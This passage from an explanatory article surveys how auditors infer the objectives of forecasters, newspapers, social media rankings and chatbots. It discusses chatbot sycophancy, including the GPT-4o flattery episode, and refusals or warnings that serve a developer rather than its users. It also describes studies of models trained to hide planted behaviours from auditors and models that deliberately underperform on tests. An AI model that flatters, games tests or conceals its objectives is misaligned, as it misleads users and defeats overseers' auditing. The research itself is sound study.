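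The survey is also anonymous, so it offers no publicity. Gemmi and Valchev reply that economists submit the same numbers to surveys that publish their names. They estimate that economists' true disagreement is 20–80% smaller than it appears in the survey. In their model, trying to stand out makes individual forecasts worse but improves the average, because each economist reveals more private information and their errors tend to cancel out.

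Other research gives reasons for caution. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that people who don't call themselves professional forecasters also revise their forecasts too much, although they presumably have less to gain from publicity. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, report that many patterns in forecast errors fail to predict errors in later data. An auditor who finds such a pattern should check whether it continues before attributing it to an objective.

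### Newspapers and the slant that would maximise profit

Newspapers choose which events to report and how to describe them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, estimated the choices American daily newspapers would make if they wanted only to maximise profit, and compared these with what the newspapers published.

They first measured each newspaper's slant by how closely its language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. For example, Republicans favour the phrase "death tax" for the US tax on inheritances, while Democrats usually call it the "estate tax". They then estimated how slant affected demand for a newspaper, calculated the most profitable slant for each one, and compared it with the actual slant.

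As a simplified example, suppose slant runs from 0, for entirely Democratic language, to 1, for entirely Republican language. A newspaper sells best in a city when its slant is 0.40 and in the suburbs when its slant is 0.52. The city has three times as many potential readers, and sales in each place fall with the square of the distance from the readers' preferred slant. The most profitable slant is 0.43, the average of the two preferred slants weighted by the number of potential readers. A paper close to 0.43 would be doing what a profit-seeking owner would want. If the owner's politics were at 0.60, a paper that followed them would be noticeably more Republican.

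This method's advantage is that it predicts a particular choice as well as the direction of a bias. Researchers can also estimate the best slant from readers' purchases without assuming that newspapers are trying to achieve it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers had an economically significant preference for news that matched their politics and that newspapers responded strongly to it. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in measured slant. The owner's identity explained far less, and there was no significant correlation between owners' ideology and their papers' slant.

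The 20% figure is the share of the variation in slant between newspapers that readers' political preferences explain, not the weight that newspapers gave to their readers. If those preferences were the same in every city, they would explain none of the variation, even if every editor tried only to please readers. Errors in measuring slant would also lower the percentage.

The weak role of owners is evidence against the rival explanation that newspapers spread their owners' views. In their 2006 working paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro also examined pressure from politicians, reporters' own tastes and competition between newspapers. Reporters' tastes are particularly hard to rule out, because reporters who live in a conservative city may write conservative articles without trying to attract readers. A newspaper may also have changed its readers' politics. To rule this out, an auditor needs to use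 differences in readers' politics that the newspaper couldn't have caused, such as those linked to long-standing religious habits.

Even a close match wouldn't show that editors had calculated the most profitable slant, because newspapers that misjudged their readers may have closed, leaving those whose slant happened to suit the market. The study also measured the political associations of newspapers' language, not the accuracy of their reporting.

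For DraftKings, the bookmaker in Dmochowski's baseball study, the same method puts the most profitable amount of shading at roughly three times the most that the baseball data allow. The popular side's share of the money was about 27 points above the balancing share. Each point of shading would raise the balancing share by one point and, by Dmochowski's estimate, reduce the actual share by about 0.2 points. The extra profit depends on the shading multiplied by the remaining gap between the two shares, so it would peak at about 11 points of shading. DraftKings may not have been trying to exploit its customers' preferences. The calculation could also be wrong about demand, because the published percentages don't show how many customers would leave for a rival.

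## Audits of recommender systems and chatbots in use

Social networks choose what to show each user separately, many times a day. X, known as Twitter until July 2023, gathers about 1,500 posts that a user might see and ranks them for the "For You" feed. The ranking depends on forecasts but isn't itself a forecast, so an auditor can't check it against later events.

### Rankings built from predicted reactions

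For each post, X's software predicts how likely the user is to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counted for only 5. Suppose the software has to rank two posts, and only the reply weight changes:

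| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| B | 6% | 1% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The change puts A above B, although the predictions are the same. An auditor with X's records could check those predictions, at least for the posts X showed, by counting how many people replied to posts like B. But no later event could prove that B belonged above A. As Li and Gao point out, predicting reactions is forecasting, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

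The order does contain some information about the weights. An auditor who knew the predictions in the table and the weights on likes and reposts could infer from B's first place that the reply weight was above 6.7. The order alone can show only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling all of them would leave the feed unchanged. Outsiders have rarely had the predictions, and most have instead measured which kinds of posts a ranking favours.

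### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, also asked users which posts they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

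The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
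| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The last two are the most informative about the objective. If Twitter had ranked political tweets by what users said they wanted, and predicted that well, the tweets it chose shouldn't have scored below tweets chosen only for being recent. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. An audience-response objective explains both results. Twitter may also have wanted to satisfy users' stated preferences but lacked the data, since platforms seldom ask people about individual posts.

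The ranking increased anger, but this doesn't establish that anyone at Twitter wanted angry users. If angry tweets attract replies, a ranking that rewards replies will promote them even if nobody gave anger a weight. Some of the difference may also arise because Twitter's ranking could include tweets from people the user didn't follow.

Milli and colleagues had tried to predict the effects of Twitter's ranking from its objective. They reasoned that platforms keep the rankings that bring users back and that people return to a site that makes them feel good, so they expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. An auditor inferring the objective from readers' emotions would need the same uncertain assumption about why people return.

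The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. A one-sided feed is poor evidence that a platform optimizes for engagement, since a platform that gave users what they asked for might also produce one. This analysis was exploratory, and Twitter's ranking had chosen half of the available tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large election survey.

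Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar result for 715 X users surveyed about their personal values. The For You feed favoured posts that conflicted with those values, and users were more likely to react to such posts. This is consistent with the earlier audit, in which users slightly preferred Twitter's choices overall, because people may want to read some things they disagree with.

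### Accounts run by AI

An auditor studying real users can't observe how the platform X would have treated the same person at a different age. To address this, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used 1,120 accounts run by GPT-4o in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas based on census and political survey data and assigned 80 accounts to each. From the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 until 28 November, the accounts browsed both the For You feed and the chronological feed. For each post, GPT-4o decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

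The table shows relative changes between the two feeds, so an increase of 23.3% means that right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
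| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

If X had only matched posts to each account's politics, left-leaning accounts should not have seen more right-leaning posts. X may have favoured right-leaning posts deliberately. Alternatively, those posts may have attracted more reactions in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, and X may have relied on general popularity because the new accounts had little history. Both explanations predict similar feeds. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to compare left- and right-leaning posts for which X predicted the same reactions.

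A randomised experiment with real users leaves the same ambiguity about the algorithm's objective. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports that people assigned to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 engaged more and moved towards more conservative opinions, compared with people assigned to a chronological feed. An engagement objective would predict the increase in engagement, but the shift in opinion could be a by-product of that objective or a separate objective.

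Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or guess, without changing the persona's instructions. Average effects were close to zero. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects differed between personas for all six kinds of content measured. As with the odds on national football teams, averaging had hidden effects in opposite directions. This is good evidence that X's system responds to these signals, but it could simply have learned that older and younger people react differently.

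An auditor can test how much engagement can explain by building a ranking that has no other objective. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which its researchers compared such a feed, designed to resemble those of X and Meta, with a chronological feed and a third feed that demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. If a pure engagement ranking, given the same posts and users, favoured right-leaning content as much as X does, an auditor would not need to suppose that X had a political aim.

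### What X's published code confirmed

Twitter published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, about a month after Milli and colleagues had finished collecting data. The code contained the weighted sum of predicted reactions, which confirmed outsiders' belief that Twitter ranked by engagement. Outsiders had also suspected that paying subscribers got extra reach. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) found that the code could multiply a subscriber's score by four for the subscriber's followers and by two for everyone else.

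People who had the code also drew wrong conclusions from it. Some early readers thought that Twitter demoted tweets about Ukraine, but Messing found that the relevant lines belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product. The code also labelled tweets by the company's owner, Elon Musk, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* treats the Musk label as evidence of a preference for Musk's posts. According to Messing, Twitter used these labels to measure how its changes affected each group. Such measurements could have influenced which changes Twitter kept, but the labels alone don't show that Twitter boosted anyone's tweets.

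Large weights are easy to misread too. In 2023, Twitter's formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, but replies are rarer. If a typical post had a 3% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, likes would add 0.015 to its score and replies 0.0135. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the formula also put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a user clicking "not interested in this tweet". Twitter therefore took some account of what users said they didn't want, though this could also help keep them on the site.

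The next major release, in September 2025, was less informative about rewards. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the For You feed backwards through about 615,000 lines of code. The main ranking model predicted 15 kinds of reaction, but X set all 30 weights to zero in the public version and kept the real values elsewhere, so outsiders could not learn which reactions it rewarded.

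The explicit boosts for paying subscribers no longer operated. But the ranking model still received each author's subscription status and could have learned to raise or lower scores based on it. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell what it had learned, because X hadn't released the model. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current feed never ran. If they hadn't checked whether the code was still in use, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had apparently abandoned.

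X disclosed much more in August 2026. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, the release included the weights, and outsiders could run the ranker themselves. An auditor could now give the ranker posts from a real feed and see whether it puts them in the same order. Outsiders have long been unable to confirm that X uses the code it publishes, and this test would help.

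Even the true weights wouldn't fully explain X's objective. Li and Gao presume that replies had a high weight because they take effort and so are a better sign of a post's quality. X may also have valued replies because they bring the original author back to the site. An auditor also couldn't easily have worked out the weights from the feed's effects. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of links to unreliable websites, and sometimes increased it.

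### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a rare case in which users judged a chatbot's objective from its answers and the developer then described the training. One user wrote in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more serious example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

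These answers were good evidence that something in the training favoured approval. A model that merely lacks knowledge shouldn't make mistakes that consistently match what each user wants to hear. The change also coincided with an update, while the users and their questions stayed much the same. But users couldn't tell whether the change came from ratings, instructions to be supportive or the model's memory of earlier conversations.

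OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, which it called an early assessment, OpenAI pointed to the new reward based on users' ratings, among other changes, and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI would have had to train the same model without the ratings to measure their effect alone, and its account describes no such experiment.

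So users who suspected that the model had learned to please them were largely right. The forum user described the flattery as manipulation, but OpenAI's account doesn't support that. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but one of its training rewards encouraged it. OpenAI has an interest in making the episode look like an accident, although it also made the embarrassing admission that it had ignored a warning.

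Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. An auditor who calls an answer sycophantic under that definition has already inferred the model's objective. It is safer to record that the model agreed with a false statement and then investigate why.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they weren't checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts.

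That trial had a flaw that an outside auditor could easily repeat. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to decide whether it was better, so a model that had learned to win approval dishonestly would pass. The trial needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve, such as whether the model corrected users who were wrong.

The date of a test also matters. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. Someone who tested ChatGPT that Monday could have reached either the new model with the changed prompt or the old model, and so could have misjudged the effect of the training.

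### Advertising and engagement in chatbots

Approval, time spent and advertising revenue are different rewards. OpenAI used ratings in GPT-4o's training but monitored usage only when testing the update, so the episode isn't evidence that it trained the model to keep people talking. Chatbots and recommender systems may become harder to separate. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its social networks and advertising.

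An auditor could look for the influence of advertising by comparing versions of a chatbot with and without adverts. Suppose a hotel chain starts advertising, and the share of relevant answers that recommend it rises from 30% to 45% in the version with adverts. In the advert-free version the share rises from 30% to 38%, perhaps because the chain has cut its prices. The seven-point difference between the two increases is a better estimate of the effect of advertising than the full 15 points. Something other than advertising could still explain the difference if the two versions run different models or serve different customers.

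Engagement is harder to isolate as an objective because a useful chatbot also keeps people talking. A question at the end of an answer might clarify a vague request, or it might prolong the conversation. To tell which, an auditor could vary how much detail the user provides. If the chatbot asks just as many questions when the user has already given all the necessary detail, the need for clarification probably doesn't explain them.

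### Hedging and refusal

A developer can reduce its own risk by training a chatbot to refuse difficult questions or surround its answers with warnings. The stated reason for a restriction may not be the real one. Bekavac and Mayer describe files from Meta's Muse agent, dated September 2026, in which a list of blocked websites called the "safety blocklist" included the BBC, *The New York Times* and the Associated Press. Meta may have wanted to avoid disputes with publishers, for example, but the list doesn't show why the sites were blocked.

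If a chatbot's warnings reflect real uncertainty, they should appear more often on answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 medical answers and get 900 right. One adds a warning to 95% of its answers, right or wrong. The other adds a warning to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones.

| Chatbot | Answers with a warning | Share of those that are wrong | Share of other answers that are wrong |
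|---|---|---|---|
| Warns almost always | 950 | 10% | 10% |
| Warns mainly when wrong | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |

The first chatbot's warnings don't help users judge which answers to trust. The warnings may reflect a policy of avoiding blame, or the model might be unable to recognise its own mistakes. To find out, the auditor could ask it for the probability that each answer is correct. If answers it rates at 99% are right about 99% of the time and still carry the warning, the model has information that its warnings don't reflect. The developer's training may have distorted the stated probabilities too, so the auditor should also ask each question many times and check how often the answer changes.

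A warning can be sensible even when a chatbot is 99% confident, because a medical mistake may do great harm. The referral cutoff calculated earlier couldn't distinguish concern for patients from fear of lawsuits, but varying the harm caused by withholding specific help might. The auditor could ask about the same emergency twice, once as a user near a hospital and once as a user six hours away. A chatbot trained to protect patients, unlike one trained to protect its developer, has reason to give the distant user more specific help, because "see a doctor" is much less useful to that user. The comparison would fail if the model didn't treat the stated location as true, or if the right treatment depended on the distance.

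Other subjects call for different comparisons. A chatbot might decline to give polling hours because they change and it can't look them up. If it also won't name the winner of an election 20 years ago, uncertainty doesn't explain that refusal, but the cause could just as easily be a crude filter on the word "election" as an attempt to avoid seeming biased. For a question about a legal filing deadline, the auditor could paste in the statute that sets it, which removes most of the uncertainty about the date but leaves the developer's legal risk roughly unchanged. If the chatbot gives the date only when given the statute, it probably lacked the information before. If it still tells the user to consult a lawyer instead of giving the date, exposure management becomes much more likely.

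## Controlled experiments on language models

Language models are easier to test than bookmakers because a researcher can repeat a question and change only the description of the person asking. If the model's objective is accuracy and the description contains no information about the right answer, the answers should differ only by chance, and repeated runs show how large those chance differences are. Researchers can also train an objective into a model and test whether auditors find it. They could not check the bookmaker studies this way because nobody outside the firms knew the true objective.

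### The same conflict from both sides

Mrinank Sharma and co-authors established the basic method in 2023, when they showed that chatbots changed their feedback and even their factual answers to match users' stated views. More recent experiments cover personal advice, where there is often no agreed right answer.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed every poster, but the models cleared 51% of them on average. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

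Comparisons with people can't distinguish flattery from a difference in standards, since the models may be less harsh than Reddit users. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, dealt with this by giving the models both sides of a dispute. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. The models had to say either that the narrator was at fault or that they weren't. A model that applied one moral standard, whatever it was, should have cleared only one of the two people. On average, the 11 models cleared both in 48% of disputes.

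That figure could still include some general leniency. Suppose a model clears 95% of the people whom the forum supported and 51% of those whom it blamed, regardless of who tells the story. It would clear both people in about 48% of disputes without favouring the user. The rewritten story may also differ in which facts it emphasises, not only in its audience. A version told by an uninvolved neighbour would help. If the model blames the wrongdoer in that version but clears the same person when that person tells the story, general leniency can't explain the difference.

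In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) took 30 decision problems from economics, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and wrote two opening messages for each, with the user leaning in opposite directions. The chatbots in their main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were 23 percentage points more likely to mention an argument in their first reply if it favoured the user's leaning. They then sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend among models released since 2024.

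### How much agreement users want

If developers were choosing the amount of sycophancy that users like best, users should prefer current models to both less and more sycophantic ones. Two sets of experiments fit this prediction. In one, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either about as affirming as commercial models or much less so. People rated the affirming chatbots' answers 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use them again.

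Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, which raised the share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. Their 1,500 participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

This resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's test of whether newspapers chose the most profitable slant, but is much less precise. People discussing a quarrel may want more support than people choosing an investment, so the two experiments may not belong on the same curve. Developers could also have reached a popular level of sycophancy by accident, for example by training on human ratings without checking what the raters favored.

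### Testing the product that people use

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model. Most people use a website or app, where the company may add instructions, safety filters or memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares the two, using 1,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 1,000 disputes told from both sides. The table shows averages across four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing and telling both sides of a dispute that they are not at fault.

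| Model | Sycophantic answers through the API | Sycophantic answers on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The difference was larger than average for DeepSeek, which cleared both sides in 82.3% of disputes through the API but only 43.0% on its website. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers submitted each dispute three times on the websites, all three results agreed in 91% of cases.

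The figures for the three American products may be higher because companies added instructions to make their consumer chatbots warmer. But Klem and Peters couldn't see the chatbots' instructions or isolate their effect, and the website might send some questions to a different version of the model. An auditor who relies on a company's API results could therefore overestimate or underestimate the figure for its consumer product.

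### When a user's opinion is evidence

A model should take some of what users tell it into account, such as a nut allergy when it suggests a recipe. In many of the economists' decision problems, the best choice depended on what the user valued, so the user's leaning was useful information. Even in problems with a correct answer, consulting the ordinary chatbot made participants' decisions more accurate, although the chatbot favoured their initial leaning.

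A user's opinion can also be evidence about a fact. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model gives A an 80% chance. The user then says that the answer is B. If users who volunteer an opinion on such questions are right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A = (0.80/0.20) × (0.25/0.75) = 1.33

Suppose a language model gives answer A an 80% chance of being correct and answer B 20%, and then a user says the answer is B. If such users are independently right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of A to 57%, so the model should be less confident but still choose A. If they are right 90% of the time, the chance of A falls to 31%, and the model should switch to B. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research that measures sycophancy against this Bayesian standard and finds that models move further towards users' beliefs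 than the evidence justifies.

It is hard to know how reliable the user is, but an experiment can avoid this problem by attributing the same opinion to someone else. The prompt could include either "I think the answer is B" or "My colleague thinks the answer is B", with the same description of the speaker's expertise. If the model moves further towards B in the first case, an objective of pleasing the user would explain the difference, but the strength of the evidence would not. Research reviewed by Klem and Peters found differences between prompts that began "I believe" and those that began "They believe".

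### What happens when users push back

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests of how models react to disagreement. They showed a model a question, its earlier answer and one line from the user, then asked it to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the user's line, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure.

The table shows how much two kinds of user statement increased the rate at which four models changed their judgement of 240 short moral stories. The user either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly disputed the answer without offering an alternative.

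| Model | Opposite opinion (percentage points) | Mild dispute (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten models, the sycophancy ranking based on user opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking based on disputes. Of these four models, GPT-5 mini would appear the most sycophantic in a test that used only opinions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in a test that used only disputes. A general tendency to please users should have made the two rankings similar. Some models may treat an opinion as evidence, and others may treat a challenge as a request to check their work, but the moral stories can't show whether either reaction was reasonable.

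Both kinds of line had effects almost 40 percentage points larger on stories where the model's judgement varied when researchers repeated the question unchanged. Bayes' rule predicts a pattern like this, because weak evidence should change an uncertain judgement more often than a confident one. But on stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same judgement all 21 times, it still changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often than in the control. That is harder to justify, though 21 identical answers are compatible with up to a 13% chance of giving the other one.

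A model's first answer may also differ from its usual one. Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 80% of runs and acceptable in the rest. If an experiment happens to start from "acceptable", the model is likely to return to "wrong" when asked again, and an auditor could mistake this for giving in to the user. Huang and Zhang found that nine of ten models often returned to their usual judgement, almost regardless of what the user said.

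The experiments also covered arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Two models could therefore change the same number of answers while one became more accurate and the other less, so an auditor should count corrections and new errors separately.

### Models trained to win an audience

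All of these experiments start from a model whose training is at least partly secret. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave models an audience-response objective themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played 20 different readers, who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most readers chose.

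The table gives the results of a second version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. The gain in win rate is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its original version, as judged by the simulated readers. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
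|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the new falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The simulated readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't penalize invented details. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of choices, so its gain wasn't limited to simulated readers.

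Most of the increases El and Zou report were small in absolute terms, although they emphasise the percentages, including a 189% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation. Each task had 1,024 test items, so with one message per item, Llama's misleading sales pitches would have risen from about 23 to 27. By a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, Qwen's increase on social media is the only one in the table clearly larger than chance would explain. The increases are more convincing together, because various kinds of harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons El and Zou highlight.

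The tenth, Llama's social media disinformation, fell. An auditor comparing the two versions of Llama who assumed that the more truthful one had the accuracy objective would wrongly pick the one trained to please readers. Checking which version the audience preferred would have correctly identified the one trained to please, but its gain in audience preference was only 2.4 points.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

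In another kind of experiment, auditors try to identify an objective that researchers have trained into a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers.

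This suggests that outputs may not be enough, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. In another 2025 exercise, Jordan Taylor and co-authors similarly found that auditors with only outputs couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests repeatable. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, agreeing with their mistakes or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

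| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Also answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Also messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Also the model's continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also answers produced while shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

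The three best tools used only the model's outputs, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window. They used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than it did through ordinary conversation. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models and distracted the investigator with others.

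These results contradict the 2025 exercise less than they first seem to. The successful human teams had the training data, which is much closer to a record of the objective than measurements of internal activity are. The investigator here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a stronger one would probably use every tool better.

How a model was trained mattered as much as the tools. Having the model continue plain text exposed the behaviour in 87% of runs when it had learned that behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. When a model had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know which case that model more closely resembled.

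In one planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. When it used the tool that had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Changing the apparent audience is therefore a powerful test only if the auditor includes the audience that triggers the behaviour.

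AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Suppose 50 of 1,000 commercial models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects 58% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 29 models correctly and 95 incorrectly, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged models would have one.

An auditor who correctly identifies a model's behaviour still hasn't shown what caused it. The flattering models in AuditBench were trained on examples or descriptions of flattery and were never rewarded for winning users' approval. A model trained on users' ratings could give the same answers.

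### Recovering a reward from answers

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the reward itself. In 2024, Jared Joselowitz and co-authors applied it to language models trained to avoid toxic text. Their best reward function predicted people's preferences between texts with just over 80% accuracy. They also ran into the problem described earlier, that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

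An inferred reward can predict most of a model's choices and still misidentify its objective. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, and the user already holds the correct view in 920 of them. A model that always agreed with the user would choose the correct answer in those 920 cases, so a reward for correctness would predict 92% of its choices. Only the other 80 pairs could show that the reward was wrong, so the auditor should report accuracy on them separately or collect many more like them.

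When developers have released their training data, examining it may be easier than reconstructing the reward. Cheng and colleagues applied the ELEPHANT measures to human preference datasets that developers use in training and found that the datasets rewarded sycophancy. A developer who trained on such data to make a model more helpful could end up making it more sycophantic, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

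### Models trained to forecast accurately

AlphaBet, the forecasting model introduced earlier, is the opposite case because its makers rewarded it with a proper scoring rule. To separate the effect of finding better evidence from that of reporting better probabilities, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, then gave the same articles to different models. With identical articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original's. Using the trained model's articles instead of the original's improved various models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

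An auditor could use saved articles to look for an audience-response objective too. The model would forecast a company's profits twice from the same articles, once for a user who owned the company's shares and once for a user who had bet against them. If the forecasts differed consistently, the evidence couldn't be the cause.

Calibration reveals less about the objective than one might expect, even when the training score is known. Ye and colleagues work out how far the training method mentioned earlier, which divides rewards by how much they vary, shifts the probability a model learns to report. For an outcome k with true probability q(k), the new target is approximately proportional to

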